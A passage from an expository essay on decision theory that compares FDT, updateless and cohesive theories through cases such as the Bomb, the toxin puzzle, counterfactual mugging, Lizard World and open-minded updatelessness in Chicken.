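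Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of result in a milder case, which they call the Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish material damaging to both sides, at a cost of $1,000,000 each, unless the agent sends $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses even with the letter in hand and even knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake, and it loses the million. (They say it would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. By their own arithmetic this should be 0.11%.)

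FDT's recommendation in the Bomb case likewise depends on how accurate the predictor is. If losing your life counts as losing $1,000,000, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use for the dying hitchhiker, Left is the better policy only when the predictor errs less than about once in 10,000 predictions. If she is right 99% of the time, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of $10,000 and a policy of taking Right has an expected cost of $99, so FDT recommends Right. Some of the horror at the original case may come from doubting its numbers. Anyone who firmly intended to take Left and then saw a bomb would have good reason to suspect that the predictor was less reliable than claimed. But MacAskill stipulates her reliability, and most people would still pay the $100.

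Guaranteed Payoffs implies that a hitchhiker who has reached the city should keep his $1,000, since he too is certain of the state of the world and of what each act will bring. It also implies that anyone who sees two full boxes should take both. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should obviously pay the driver can't appeal to this principle against FDT, and needs another reason to treat the bomb differently.

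### Satan's Apple and the Binding Principle

If an agent does badly because it never committed, we might blame its decision theory or its lack of a way to commit. According to the Binding Principle, the fault is the lack of a way to commit. The main example is Satan's Apple, in which Eve loses Eden by accepting one tempting piece of the apple after another.

Arntzenius and colleagues distinguish two versions. In the one where Eve chooses all her pieces at once, each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the rest, but it doesn't follow that she should take every piece. She has no best choice, since adding a piece would improve any finite selection, but she can pick some very large number and stay in Eden.

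If she chooses one piece at a time, the answer depends on whether she can bind herself and on how she thinks each choice affects later ones. If she believes taking the first piece would lead her to take them all, she should refuse it. But if she can't bind herself and is sure that no choice influences another, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece. A plan to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because when she gets there, taking another still looks better than stopping.

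To make this easier to accept, they imagine that Eve has infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding whether to take one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so he does best for her by taking piece 37, and the same is true of every other adviser and his piece. They conclude that agents like Eve are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

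The binding would have to be extraordinarily strong. In a footnote they credit Jamie Dreier with the observation that even a tiny risk of lapsing would ruin Eve. If she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each piece, she would take infinitely many pieces with probability 1. In Newcomb's problem the same risk would hardly matter, because the agent acts only once.

Meacham rejects the Binding Principle by comparing it with a defense of CDT in another case. Death will wait for a man tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, having chosen the city by reliably predicting where the man would go. Under CDT, as soon as the man expects to be in one city, the other looks safer. Some causal theorists reply that he should let a random device that Death can't predict choose for him. Meacham answers that a man with such a device faces a different problem, because he has a 50% chance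 of surviving, while the man in the original question has no device and almost no chance.

An option to bind oneself changes a problem, just as omniscience would. Meacham remarks that omniscience would also be useful, but nobody excuses a theory for giving bad advice to people who aren't omniscient. He accepts that if *no* rule could avoid a disaster without binding, we shouldn't hold the disaster against any one rule. But some rules do avoid it, such as his own "cohesive" theory, which tells agents to do what they would initially have bound themselves to do. Greene agrees that Eve's inability to bind herself is no excuse, and thinks that someone who cares only about the effects of single acts should simply admit that rational agents can end up ruined.

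This reply to the Binding Principle is also an objection to the argument from precommitment. If adding a binding option makes a problem a different one, then what an agent would have done with that option doesn't settle what it should do without it. Meacham avoids this objection because he does not infer his rule from the rationality of binding. He thinks we have reason to accept the rule to the extent that its advice seems right.

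Meacham admits that his rule sometimes seems to give the wrong advice. A recovering alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. If she could bind herself, she would bind herself to go and not drink. The rule therefore tells her to go, even though she will probably drink. Acting as if bound is risky for anyone who can't rely on themselves to carry out the rest of the plan. FDT's defenders usually discuss agents with a single act to perform, who don't face this danger.

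### Intending at midnight, drinking in the afternoon

The toxin puzzle separates planning from acting further. In the original version, from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day. If you have the intention, you get the money in the morning and keep it whether or not you drink.

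As with Burgess's two-stage advice, the difficulty is intending at midnight to do something you will have no reason to do by the afternoon. Kavka concluded that people cannot form an intention merely because having it would benefit them; they also need a reason to do what they intend.

The billionaire in the toxin puzzle pays you for intending to drink, while Newcomb's predictor pays for an act she foresees. If at midnight you sincerely intended to drink and at noon you changed your mind, the billionaire would still have to pay. A good Newcomb predictor would have foreseen the change and left the box empty. The claim that only predictable behaviour is rewarded is therefore false of the toxin puzzle as it stands. It becomes roughly true if a clear-headed person can't intend to drink without expecting to drink, because then only people who expect to drink can collect the money.

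Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, builds a mathematical model to find the best course of action and reports that the course it selects is irrational to take. A rational player can't use the model, but Wapner thinks we can learn something about intention from its failure. Burgess, who holds that you can have a reason to intend without a reason to act, would expect this result.

The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen instead tried to show that a rational person could drink the toxin. Greene sets out their views and how they changed. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier proposed, roughly, that an agent should carry out its part of a plan if following that plan was the best option at some earlier time. He did not say which earlier time. Before the prediction, the best plan in Newcomb's problem is to take one box, but after it CDT prefers a plan to take both.

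McClennen's theory of resolute choice requires the agent to have actually resolved, at some earlier time, to follow the plan. It can therefore recommend one box to someone who hears about the game before the prediction. Someone who first hears about it afterwards has made no such resolution, and Greene points out that the theory then recommends two boxes, just as CDT does. Resolute choice thus supports keeping an actual commitment, but it doesn't support acting on one that the agent merely would have made.

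Gauthier later narrowed his proposal to say that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never adopted the plan. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because a million dollars and a day of illness are better than neither. Paying the driver also passes, because the agent would otherwise have died in the desert. Taking Left in the bomb case fails, because an agent that had never planned to take Left would have lost only $100.

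| | Toxin, after planning to drink | Bomb in view, after planning to take Left | Newcomb's problem, first heard of after the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier's first rule, with plans judged from early enough | Drink | Left | One box |
| Gauthier's later rule | Drink | Right | No plan to keep |
| McClennen's resolute choice | Drink | Left | Both boxes |

The later rule gives the answers that many people find natural in both the desert and the Bomb case. Greene notes that it fails when the plan is a threat. Suppose an agent plans to refuse all blackmail but receives a letter anyway. Refusing now costs it $1,000,000, whereas it would have paid $1,000 if it had never adopted the plan. The rule therefore no longer tells it to refuse, so the plan does not deter a blackmailer who can foresee this.

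### Can a decision begin before the prediction?

Gauthier and McClennen treat the plan and the act as separate events and ask whether the plan should govern the act. In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) treat the plan and the act as parts of one process, like a golf swing. A professional golfer's follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, so it can't affect the ball, but a golfer who doesn't intend to follow through will swing badly from the start.

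They imagine a golfer with a sore shoulder who reasons like a two-boxer. She thinks that once the club has hit the ball, the shot is already good or bad, and stopping her swing will spare her shoulder either way. She stops every time and hits one bad shot after another. In the same way, they argue, a player who will eventually take both boxes does not look like a one-boxer to the predictor at the beginning.

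A two-boxer can accept all of this. If a spectator grabbed the club just after impact, the ball would fly just as far. The shot suffers because a golfer who means to stop swings differently, and the box is empty because of the kind of person the predictor saw. Neither point settles whether a player should stop her swing after impact, or take both boxes after the prediction, if she finds that she really can.

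Viger and colleagues answer that a rational person can't make her last step independent of the earlier ones. Her beliefs, desires and decisions must fit together over time, and a committed one-boxer who switched at the last moment would be acting against her psychological history. This gives the committed one-boxer a reason to follow through, but it gives no reason to take one box to a person who has always found the two-boxing argument convincing, because taking both boxes fits her history. The view is close to McClennen's in this respect, and it does not show that someone who never committed should act as if she had.

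They agree that the link to the prediction is essential. If the contestant in their game show fell ill and a friend whom the predictor had never studied took her place, the friend should take both boxes.

They also amend Spohn's view that the player has already decided by the time of the interview, which Spohn admits sounds strange. In their version, only the first stage of the decision has taken place by then. This is more believable when the interview was an hour ago than when the prediction was made in the distant past. For these older predictions, they say the predictor foresees a long causal chain, of which only the last small part is the player's own thinking. But then only the causes of the decision, not the decision itself, go back to the time of the prediction.

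*Two-boxing is irrational* looks instead at the time between deciding and acting. Someone who has decided to take both boxes believes that B is empty, so he can only aim to get more than he *would* have got by taking one box. The paper argues that this hypothetical aim can justify an act only if it leads to an aim one can state without "would", such as having a million dollars, and that only a one-boxer has an aim of that second kind. Causal theorists will reject this requirement, since they think that choosing well consists in comparing what one gets with what one would otherwise have got.

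### Two questions with two answers

Economists have long known cases in which the best plan stops being the best act, and they call the problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic analysis in 1977. A central bank would like the public to expect low inflation. Once people have set wages and prices on that expectation, the bank can raise employment for a while by letting inflation rise. The public understands this and expects high inflation from the start. In 1982 Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter pointed out that the bank is in the same position as an agent facing Newcomb's problem:

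| | The public expects low inflation | The public expects high inflation |
|---|---|---|
| The bank keeps inflation low | Stable prices (like $1,000,000) | Recession (like $0) |
| The bank lets inflation rise | Stable prices give way to a brief boom (like $1,001,000) | High inflation without a boom (like $1,000) |

Few economists conclude that the theory of rational choice needs replacing. The bank should commit to low inflation if it can, for instance through a binding law. If it can't, and expectations are already fixed, letting inflation rise is the better act. On this view, we can't say whether to take one box or two until we know when the agent is choosing and whether it can still commit. The parallel is limited because a real central bank will face the same public next year and has a reputation to protect, while Newcomb's agent chooses only once.

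One can go further and treat commitment and choice as separate subjects. Decision theory would then cover which act is best now, while a theory of commitment would cover what an agent should bind its future self to. FDT would belong to the theory of commitment and no longer compete with CDT. Someone could say that it was wise to commit to taking Left but still irrational to take Left when faced with the bomb. Parfit says something similar about a self-interested person who makes himself trustworthy.

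People who like this division sometimes recommend making one general commitment today to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. A CDT agent would still make an exception for predictors whose information predates the commitment. Supporters think humans can ignore such predictors, because nobody has yet studied any of us closely enough to foresee whether we would make the commitment. That seems right about predictors who model a person's reasoning in detail, but it is not true of one who only asks whether you study philosophy, and the commitment would gain you nothing with her.

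The division explains why both camps find their own answer obvious, but it doesn't give one-boxers all they wanted. An agent that has made no commitment and sees two full boxes has only to decide what to do now, and it should take both. Much also depends on whether a person can commit merely by resolving to. If the resolution binds you, you will take Left, with no decision still to make. If it doesn't, you can still choose, and on this view you should pay the $100 to avoid the bomb.

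Even a person who can bind themselves just by resolving to do something would have to say more precisely what the general commitment covers. The commitments that would have been good last week may differ from those that would have been good at birth, or before a certain coin landed. Gauthier's first rule had the same gap, because "the best plan at some earlier time" doesn't identify a plan until we choose the time.

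## Which earlier standpoint has authority

Meacham does choose a time: the very beginning. Under his "cohesive" decision theory, an agent should follow the comprehensive strategy that was best by its initial beliefs and values. He scores each strategy with this formula:

CoEU(*CS*) = Σᵢ *ic*(*wᵢ* : *CS*) × *iu*(*wᵢ*)

- *CS* is the proposition that the agent acts in accordance with a particular comprehensive strategy.
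- Each *wᵢ* is one complete way the world could turn out, and Σ adds up the results for all of them.
- *ic*(*wᵢ* : *CS*) is the agent's initial degree of belief in *wᵢ*, on the supposition that it follows the strategy.
- *iu*(*wᵢ*) is the value that the agent initially placed on *wᵢ*.
- CoEU is the total, the strategy's "cohesive expected utility".

The colon in *ic*(*wᵢ* : *CS*) marks a supposition, which can be evidential or causal. In the evidential version, the expression is the ordinary probability of *wᵢ* given that the agent follows the strategy. In the causal version, it is the probability that *wᵢ* would come about if the agent followed the strategy.

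The agent finds the strategy with the highest score and does what it prescribes in the present situation. Unlike McClennen's resolute agent, it needs no willpower or earlier resolution. Evidence never changes how the strategies rank, but it can change what the agent does. For example, carrying an umbrella when rain looks likely is a good strategy even before the agent has any evidence about the weather, and the agent needs today's forecast to follow it.

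Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial beliefs rather than its current ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs, the objection begs the question, and that if it means following cohesive theory, the agent is already doing what is reasonable now. This reply shows that cohesive theory is coherent, but gives no reason to adopt it beyond the plausibility of its advice.

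### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) is a hard case for such a rule because the agent has nothing to gain by the time it acts. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay after tails. The agent had never heard of this game before and will never meet Omega again.

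Under either strategy, heads and tails each have an initial probability of 0.5, so Meacham's formula gives

- paying when asked: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950;
- refusing when asked: $0.

An agent that takes account of the result expects only to lose $100 by paying, so under both CDT and EDT it keeps its money. If *h* is the probability of heads from some standpoint, the policy of paying is worth *h* × $10,000 − (1 − *h*) × $100. This is positive whenever *h* is above 1/101, or about 1%, so paying can be the better policy from the earlier standpoint without assuming that the coin is fair.

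Online writers call an agent *updateless* if it picks the policy that is best by its earlier beliefs and follows it after learning more. They call theories built on this idea updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent that follows UDT pays both Omega and Parfit's driver. The hitchhiker who pays the driver has been rescued because he is the kind of person who pays, whereas the person who pays Omega has received nothing. Nesov adds that the coin was deterministic, so nobody can take comfort in thinking that another version of themselves is collecting the $10,000 in another branch of a quantum universe.

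One commenter defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Omega says that it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted that you would refuse to pay after tails. You would then wish you were someone who pays. If you want to be someone who does X given Y, the commenter wrote, "when Y turns up, you'd better bloody well do X". Another replied that the coin has already landed and that paying now makes no future prize more likely. The $4,950 average includes a world the agent knows it isn't in, and the dispute is over whether that world should still count.

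In a symmetrical version of the game, Omega asks for $100 after either result, and then pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid after the other one. Whichever way the coin lands, people who always pay end up $9,900 richer, and people who always refuse get nothing. This version avoids the complaint about the average, but it also weakens the case for consulting an earlier standpoint, because an EDT agent may pay on its present beliefs alone. If it expects to decide the same way after either result, it can treat paying now as evidence that it would have paid after the other one.

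An everyday comparison in the comments involves a lottery with only two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. While you are out, your friend Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Do you owe him $100? Many people would pay, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you also have a friendship to keep up, and you may want Bob to do the same again. The story also lacks the main feature of Omega's offer, because there is no condition that Bob would have kept the winnings if he had expected you not to repay him.

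Cooper and colleagues study a different way of reaching such verdicts, in which the agent keeps its present beliefs but is unsure who it is. If Newcomb's predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent might assign probability 0.5 to being the simulation. One-boxing causes the predictor to fill box B if the agent is the simulation, and costs the agent $1,000 if it isn't. CDT then favours one-boxing by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

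The same reasoning applies to counterfactual mugging. If the coin lands heads, Omega simulates an agent that hears "tails", and if it lands tails, Omega tells the real agent so. An agent that hears "tails" and thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated can expect $4,950 from paying, if it cares about the real agent's money. Cooper and colleagues extend the approach to predictors that don't run simulations, but they prove that it sometimes fails when a tiny change in the agent's policy can change the prediction abruptly.

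### A standpoint that nobody occupied

Nesov's agent learns the rules and the result of the coin toss together, so it never understood the game while still unsure about the coin. The $4,950 expected gain is therefore calculated from a standpoint the agent never occupied. Demski (2024), in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, points out that we supply the even odds ourselves when we hear that the coin landed tails and then construct a prior in which it might not have.

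Another of Nesov's commenters showed how much depends on the construction by inventing No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. Suppose a magic box contains No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. Before you open it, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. (A reader who worked this out in the comments got 9/29, or 31%, by counting Omega's $100 as $1,000.)

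Now let *p* be 50%, and suppose that Omega steps out, tosses the coin, gets tails and asks for the money. Refusing is the better policy from the standpoint you had before opening the box, by $5,000 to $2,475. Paying is better by $4,950 from the standpoint you had after opening it but before the toss. Both standpoints are earlier than the request. You can conclude that you should pay only if you ignore how the coin landed but take into account that Omega came out of the box.

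One commenter argued that once Omega has appeared, No-mega is no longer worth worrying about. Another objected that an updateless agent isn't supposed to update on who appears. In real life, the agent would have had to weigh the two long before meeting either, and most people have no considered opinion about which is more likely.

### Where an agent's beliefs begin

If we always go back as far as possible, we no longer have to choose between standpoints like these, but we still have to say what an agent's initial beliefs are. Meacham finds it "uncomfortable" to use the agent's actual first beliefs, because it seems arbitrary to favour them over, say, its last. He prefers what he calls *ur-priors*, the beliefs the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Objective Bayesians think only one set of beliefs fits this description. Subjective Bayesians allow each agent its own ur-priors, so they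 also have to say how to determine which ones a given agent has.

A related suggestion, which Meacham credits to Dennis Whitcomb, is to use the first beliefs of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. The agent would then not have to follow the confused opinions it had in infancy, but the drawback is that it would be deferring to someone who has never existed.

The agent might also not know what it first believed. For this case Meacham has a second formula, which uses the agent's present estimate of its first beliefs:

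CoEU₂(*CS*) = Σᵢ *cr*(*icᵢ*) × Σⱼ *icᵢ*(*wⱼ* : *CS*) × *u*(*wⱼ*)

Here each *icᵢ* is one set of beliefs that the agent might have started with, *cr*(*icᵢ*) is its present confidence that it started with them, and *u* is the value it places on outcomes now. Suppose an agent facing Omega is 80% confident that it started out giving heads and tails even odds, and 20% confident that it started out certain of tails. Paying is then worth 0.8 × $4,950 − 0.2 × $100 = $3,940. An agent that uses this formula can change its policy when it learns about its own past, for instance from an old diary.

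The change from *iu* to *u* matters when an agent's values change. In another of Meacham's examples, an agent at first cares only about the happiness of sentient beings and later only about money. Under the formula with *iu*, it should go on promoting happiness for the rest of its life, even after it stops caring about it. Under the formula with *u*, it should judge every strategy by how much money it brings. Ulysses wanted his earlier desires to win, but someone who wants earlier *beliefs* to have authority may well not want to give earlier *desires* the same authority, and the argument from precommitment doesn't settle whether they should.

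Meacham also sketches a version that assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent at once and scores the whole assignment by the objective ur-prior, or by one's best estimate of it. Each agent then follows its strategy in the highest-scoring assignment. This avoids choosing one agent's starting point, but only for people who believe an objective ur-prior exists.

### An older coin, or a digit of pi

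Suppose Omega tossed its coin a century before the agent existed. If the agent began life not knowing the result, its initial probability for heads is still 0.5, and paying is still worth $4,950 on the evidential version of Meacham's formula. The date of the toss makes no difference, because the probability measures the agent's ignorance. Nesov's own coin was deterministic, so physical facts presumably fixed its result long before Omega tossed it.

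The age of the coin weakens one argument for paying. People often defend the earlier standpoint by saying that the agent would gladly have agreed to a bargain before the toss. If the coin was tossed before the agent existed, the agent could never have made that bargain. It might have committed itself later, while still ignorant of the result, but it would have been betting on something already settled. Anyone who finds the case for paying weaker when the coin is older is probably thinking of the earlier standpoint as a real time in the agent's life and not just as a state of ignorance.

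In what Demski calls a *counterlogical mugging*, Omega uses a digit in the binary expansion of π instead of a coin. If the digit is 1, Omega asks for $100, and if it is 0, Omega gives $10,000 to those who would have paid. A person who hasn't worked out a distant digit may reasonably give each value a probability of 0.5. But the digit could not have been different, and an agent with unlimited computing power would always have known it.

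Meacham's candidates for the initial beliefs therefore lead to different verdicts. A real agent's first beliefs can include uncertainty about the digit, so that agent should pay. Beliefs held on no evidence are harder to interpret. If they obey the usual laws of probability, every mathematical truth has probability 1 from the start, and the agent should refuse once it knows the digit. An ideal subject would presumably know the digit too. To conclude that the agent should pay, one has to allow initial beliefs that give some probability to impossible worlds in which π has a different expansion.

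Readers of Demski's essay disagree here as well. One reader would pay every time Omega used the same coin but is inclined never to pay for a digit, because a world with a different digit would contradict other things we know. Demski finds the case for paying more compelling for a digit very far along than for one near the beginning. This suggests that how easily the answer can be found matters to people, although the values of the first digit and the trillionth are equally necessary.

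### Knowledge that was there from the start

Going back to an earlier standpoint helps only if the agent was once ignorant. Meacham describes an agent that started life certain that B is empty. By its initial beliefs, every strategy of taking only B brings $0 and every strategy of taking both boxes brings $1,000, so it should take both, even under the evidential version of cohesive theory. It has no earlier beliefs of its own that would support taking only B.

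The verdict is different with ur-priors, because beliefs held on no evidence include no information about a box's contents. The agent should then take only B, and gets nothing. Meacham concedes that one-boxing when the agent can see the contents is a counterintuitive consequence of the evidential version.

The evidential version gives these verdicts in the three cases, supposing that the agent estimates its own first beliefs correctly:

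| Initial beliefs | Coin older than the agent | Distant digit of π | B known to be empty from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's first actual beliefs | Pay | Pay | Take both |
| Beliefs held on no evidence | Pay | Refuse | Take only B |
| An ideal subject's first beliefs | Pay | Refuse | Depends on whether the ideal subject also starts out with this knowledge |
| The agent's present estimate of its first beliefs | Pay | Pay | Take both |

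Someone might argue that the agent with inborn knowledge is making a mistake because an outside observer would expect it to do worse than a committed one-boxer. If the observer knows only that the predictor's method has a 99.9% chance of success, they expect the one-boxer to get $999,000 and this agent to get $2,000. Meacham replies that if the agent doesn't know the chances, the comparison merely relies on its ignorance. If it does know them, its poor results are unsurprising, because its initial beliefs violate a principle like David Lewis's Principal Principle, which says roughly that one's degrees of belief should match the known chances.

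The reply is convincing if nothing supports the agent's inborn certainty. But if a designer looked into the box and gave the agent a true record of its contents, the agent is like someone who has seen how a fair coin landed. Nobody expects that person to keep assigning heads a probability of 0.5.

### A date for CDT, missing news for EDT

CDT and EDT differ in what they require of an earlier standpoint. Cooper and colleagues discuss a predictor who relies on the agent's genes, and use a predictor with 75% accuracy in a separate example. Together, they give the following verdicts on which policy is best:

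| Moment from which one judges the policy | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before conception, imagining that the agent can choose its own genes | One box ($750,000 against $251,000) | One box ($750,000 against $251,000) |
| Any time after birth, before anyone opens B | One box ($750,000 against $251,000) | Both boxes (better by $1,000) |

A policy adopted after birth can't affect the agent's genes, so CDT recommends one-boxing only if we imagine the agent choosing its policy before its own conception, which Cooper and colleagues allow "in principle". EDT gives the same verdict at both times because one-boxing is equally good evidence of one-boxing genes at either. Cooper and colleagues remark that their evidential standard matches CDT's verdict from a standpoint so early that every connection between the policy and the prediction is causal.

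A causal theorist who wants to follow the policy that was best "in advance" must therefore choose a date and defend it. An evidential theorist doesn't have to in Newcomb's original problem, since any moment before box B is opened will do. But when the agent has received news, such as the predictor's letter about termites or Omega's announcement that the coin landed tails, the evidential theorist must also choose, by deciding which news to leave out.

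In counterfactual mugging, we may need to specify both when the earlier standpoint is and what the agent doesn't yet know. If Omega predicts from the agent's genes, a CDT agent that hears about the game before the coin toss has no reason to commit to paying, because committing can't affect the prediction and would cost $50 on average. An EDT agent would commit, as long as it didn't yet know the result of the toss.

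### When the prior is poor

An agent that judges every policy by its first beliefs has to live with whatever those beliefs were. Demski illustrates the danger with Lizard World, whose inhabitants approve of agents that act on what they have learned. The lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to do so everywhere else. Suppose an agent began with a 1% probability of ending up in Lizard World, where it would get $1,000,000 for being someone who refuses Omega on Earth, and a 99% probability of ending up on Earth and playing Omega's game. (Demski's own example uses a 50% probability and no sums of money.) By its initial beliefs,

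- paying on Earth is worth 0.99 × $4,950 = $4,900.50;
- refusing on Earth is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

The agent therefore refuses Omega, even if it has lived on Earth for fifty years and is as sure as anyone that it isn't in Lizard World. Its policy is still the best one by the probabilities it started with.

A commenter objected that ordinary Bayesian agents have the same problem. An agent that starts out confident that a god will reward it after death for not eating apples may avoid apples all its life. The commenter thought the solution was to start with a reasonable prior, and that finding one was a job for philosophy. Demski replied that an agent that updates can at least become less confident in the god if the evidence counts against it, whereas evidence of being on Earth doesn't reduce the weight an updateless agent gives to Lizard World. This seems right, though it doesn't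 help when there is no evidence for or against the god.

More generally, Demski argues that when we say an updateless agent pays Omega, we assume that its prior matches the problem description and contains nothing else that matters. A real agent has to learn which problem it faces, so it needs a broad prior that gives some probability to a great many possible worlds, likely including a few like Lizard World. The better equipped an agent is to learn, the less certain we can be that UDT will lead it to give the textbook answer.

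Demski also imagines Omega coming back every week, always relying on the same coin flip. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for $100 each time. If it had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week. The calculation is the same each week, so an updateless agent keeps paying forever. After a hundred weeks it has given away $10,000 for the sake of a world it has known all along isn't real, and Demski expects many readers who were happy to pay the first time to have doubts by then.

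These doubts may not be about learning. As another commenter pointed out, the case closely resembles a single visit at which Omega asks for a recurring payment. An agent that would accept those terms at the start has since learned nothing relevant to them. Lizard World is the stronger example because its agent ignores decades of evidence about where it lives.

Demski's best argument for learning concerns the design of an artificial agent. Suppose we know exactly what humans value and can build a perfect updateless agent, but have to give it a prior. We would like to give it ours, but we know only that ours is one of two candidates, and acting on the wrong one, or on an even mixture of the two, would be catastrophic by our own standards. We would surely want the agent to find out which was right and then act on that one alone. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since we too are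 still working out which prior we endorse. The argument shows that an agent shouldn't be updateless about everything, but not which things it should be updateless about.

### Learning late, or learning only some things

Demski's condition of *Eventual Learning* is a compromise. At time *t*, the agent acts as an updateless agent whose prior includes everything it had learned by some earlier time *f*(*t*). *f*(*t*) grows without limit as *t* does, so the agent eventually takes account of every fact it learns.

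Suppose *f*(*t*) is always 52 weeks before *t*. If Omega returns every week about the same coin toss, the agent pays weekly for a year, $5,200 in total, and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because the latest result is always too recent to count. Even an agent that began with a poor prior would stop being concerned about lizards.

In exchange, the agent gives up consistency over time. Before the single coin lands, it can foresee that it will stop paying after a year, and that Omega will therefore stop paying it after a year if the coin lands heads. The policy has an expected value of 0.5 × $520,000 − 0.5 × $5,200 = $257,400 in total, while an agent that never stopped could expect $4,950 a week indefinitely. The agent would therefore prefer to rewrite itself so that it never takes account of the coin. The length of the delay is also arbitrary, since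 an agent with no delay meets the condition too, even though it never pays Omega.

Demski has an imaginary critic raise this objection, and replies that nobody has proved that a fully updateless agent wouldn't also rewrite itself. It might want to if it could see that its broad prior was misleading it. Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and offers it mainly to show that UDT can prevent an agent from learning.

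A second proposal keeps the agent updateless but restricts its prior. The policy that the prior favours must eventually agree with what the agent would do if it updated on any given stretch of its experience. This excludes priors that give non-negligible weight to worlds where lizards reward people for ever for what they do on Earth. The agent stays consistent, but it must treat such worlds as impossible or negligibly likely without any evidence against them. The imaginary critic says this amounts to advising people to be delusional, and Demski concedes for the moment that such worlds are possible. It is also unknown whether any prior can meet the condition and still be broad enough for the agent to learn what it needs to.

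Demski also considers treating the possible results as parties to a bargain. Omega will come five times with the same coin, and the agent has $500. Instead of averaging the two results, it picks the number of payments that maximises the *product* of its final wealth after heads and after tails, a standard solution to bargaining problems that the mathematician John Nash proposed:

| Times the agent would pay | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
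|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, which fits the feeling that one should help the other possible self, but only up to a point. The drawback is that a fair coin no longer gives each side equal weight in the ordinary way. Demski also admits that after tails the agent only loses by the deal, so it has no reason to bargain there unless the deal is part of some larger exchange.

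An agent could instead decide in advance which facts to ignore. It could choose any combination, so three facts allow eight possible commitments. Ignoring a fact here means not letting it change which policy looks best. The agent still has to notice that Omega is asking for money, or it couldn't follow a policy of paying when asked. An agent that ignored only the results of coin tosses in games like Omega's would pay, and could learn everything else as usual. One that ignored what it observed but not what it calculated would pay if the game used a coin toss, but would refuse if the game used a digit of π and the agent had calculated that digit.

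Such an agent gives up protection against cases it didn't foresee, because it has to draw up the list before it knows which facts will matter. A list that covers coins won't help it when the termite letter arrives. It may also find it hard to decide whether to ignore the answer to a mathematical question without thinking about the question, which may reveal the answer.

### Possibilities the agent had not conceived of

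All of these remedies assume that the agent's prior contains the relevant possibilities. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a forum post about artificial agents that might commit themselves before thinking of everything important, considers an agent whose prior omits one. Its example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice's opponent predicts what she will do and then moves first, and she sees that move before making her own. A normal opponent swerves if it predicts that she would keep going whatever it does, and keeps going if it predicts that she would give way. A crazy opponent always keeps going.

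To put figures on this, suppose that Alice gains $100 if only her opponent swerves, loses $50 if only she does, and loses $1,000 in a crash. Let *p* be her prior probability that the opponent is crazy. Then

- a policy of always keeping going is worth (1 − *p*) × $100 − *p* × $1,000;
- a policy of swerving if the opponent keeps going is worth −$50, since both kinds of opponent then keep going.

Keeping going is the better policy if *p* is below about 13.6%. But suppose it has never occurred to Alice that an opponent could be crazy. She commits to keeping going and expects to win $100. Then she sees the other car coming straight at her, and only then thinks of the possibility.

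A *closed-minded* updateless agent sticks to its plan and crashes. An *open-minded* one asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had thought of crazy opponents, and follows the best policy by that prior. Alice swerves if she decides that she should have given such opponents a probability of 50%, but keeps going if she decides on 5%, even though she can now tell that she is about to crash. An agent that updated on what it saw would swerve in both cases. Alice therefore still acts on an earlier standpoint, but one she has corrected by her present judgement.

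One popular rule for making the correction, *reverse Bayesianism*, requires the agent to preserve the ratios between its old probabilities. If Alice thought rain twice as likely as snow before she thought of hail, she should still think so afterwards. The rule doesn't determine how much probability hail should get. The philosophers Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that it can't hold in general, because becoming aware of a new possibility may itself be evidence about the old ones.

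Closed-mindedness avoids such questions, but it isn't always possible. A player may discover mid-game that the rules forbid the next move in her plan, and the plan includes no alternative.

Open-mindedness also lets opponents exploit Alice. Suppose she would settle on a 50% chance that her opponent is crazy, and swerve. A normal opponent who can predict this will keep going to make her think of crazy opponents and swerve. She then loses $50 to someone who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. To prevent this, she could revise her plan only when doing so doesn't let opponents exploit her. In this game she would then have to keep going, which by her revised prior has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $1,000 = −$450.

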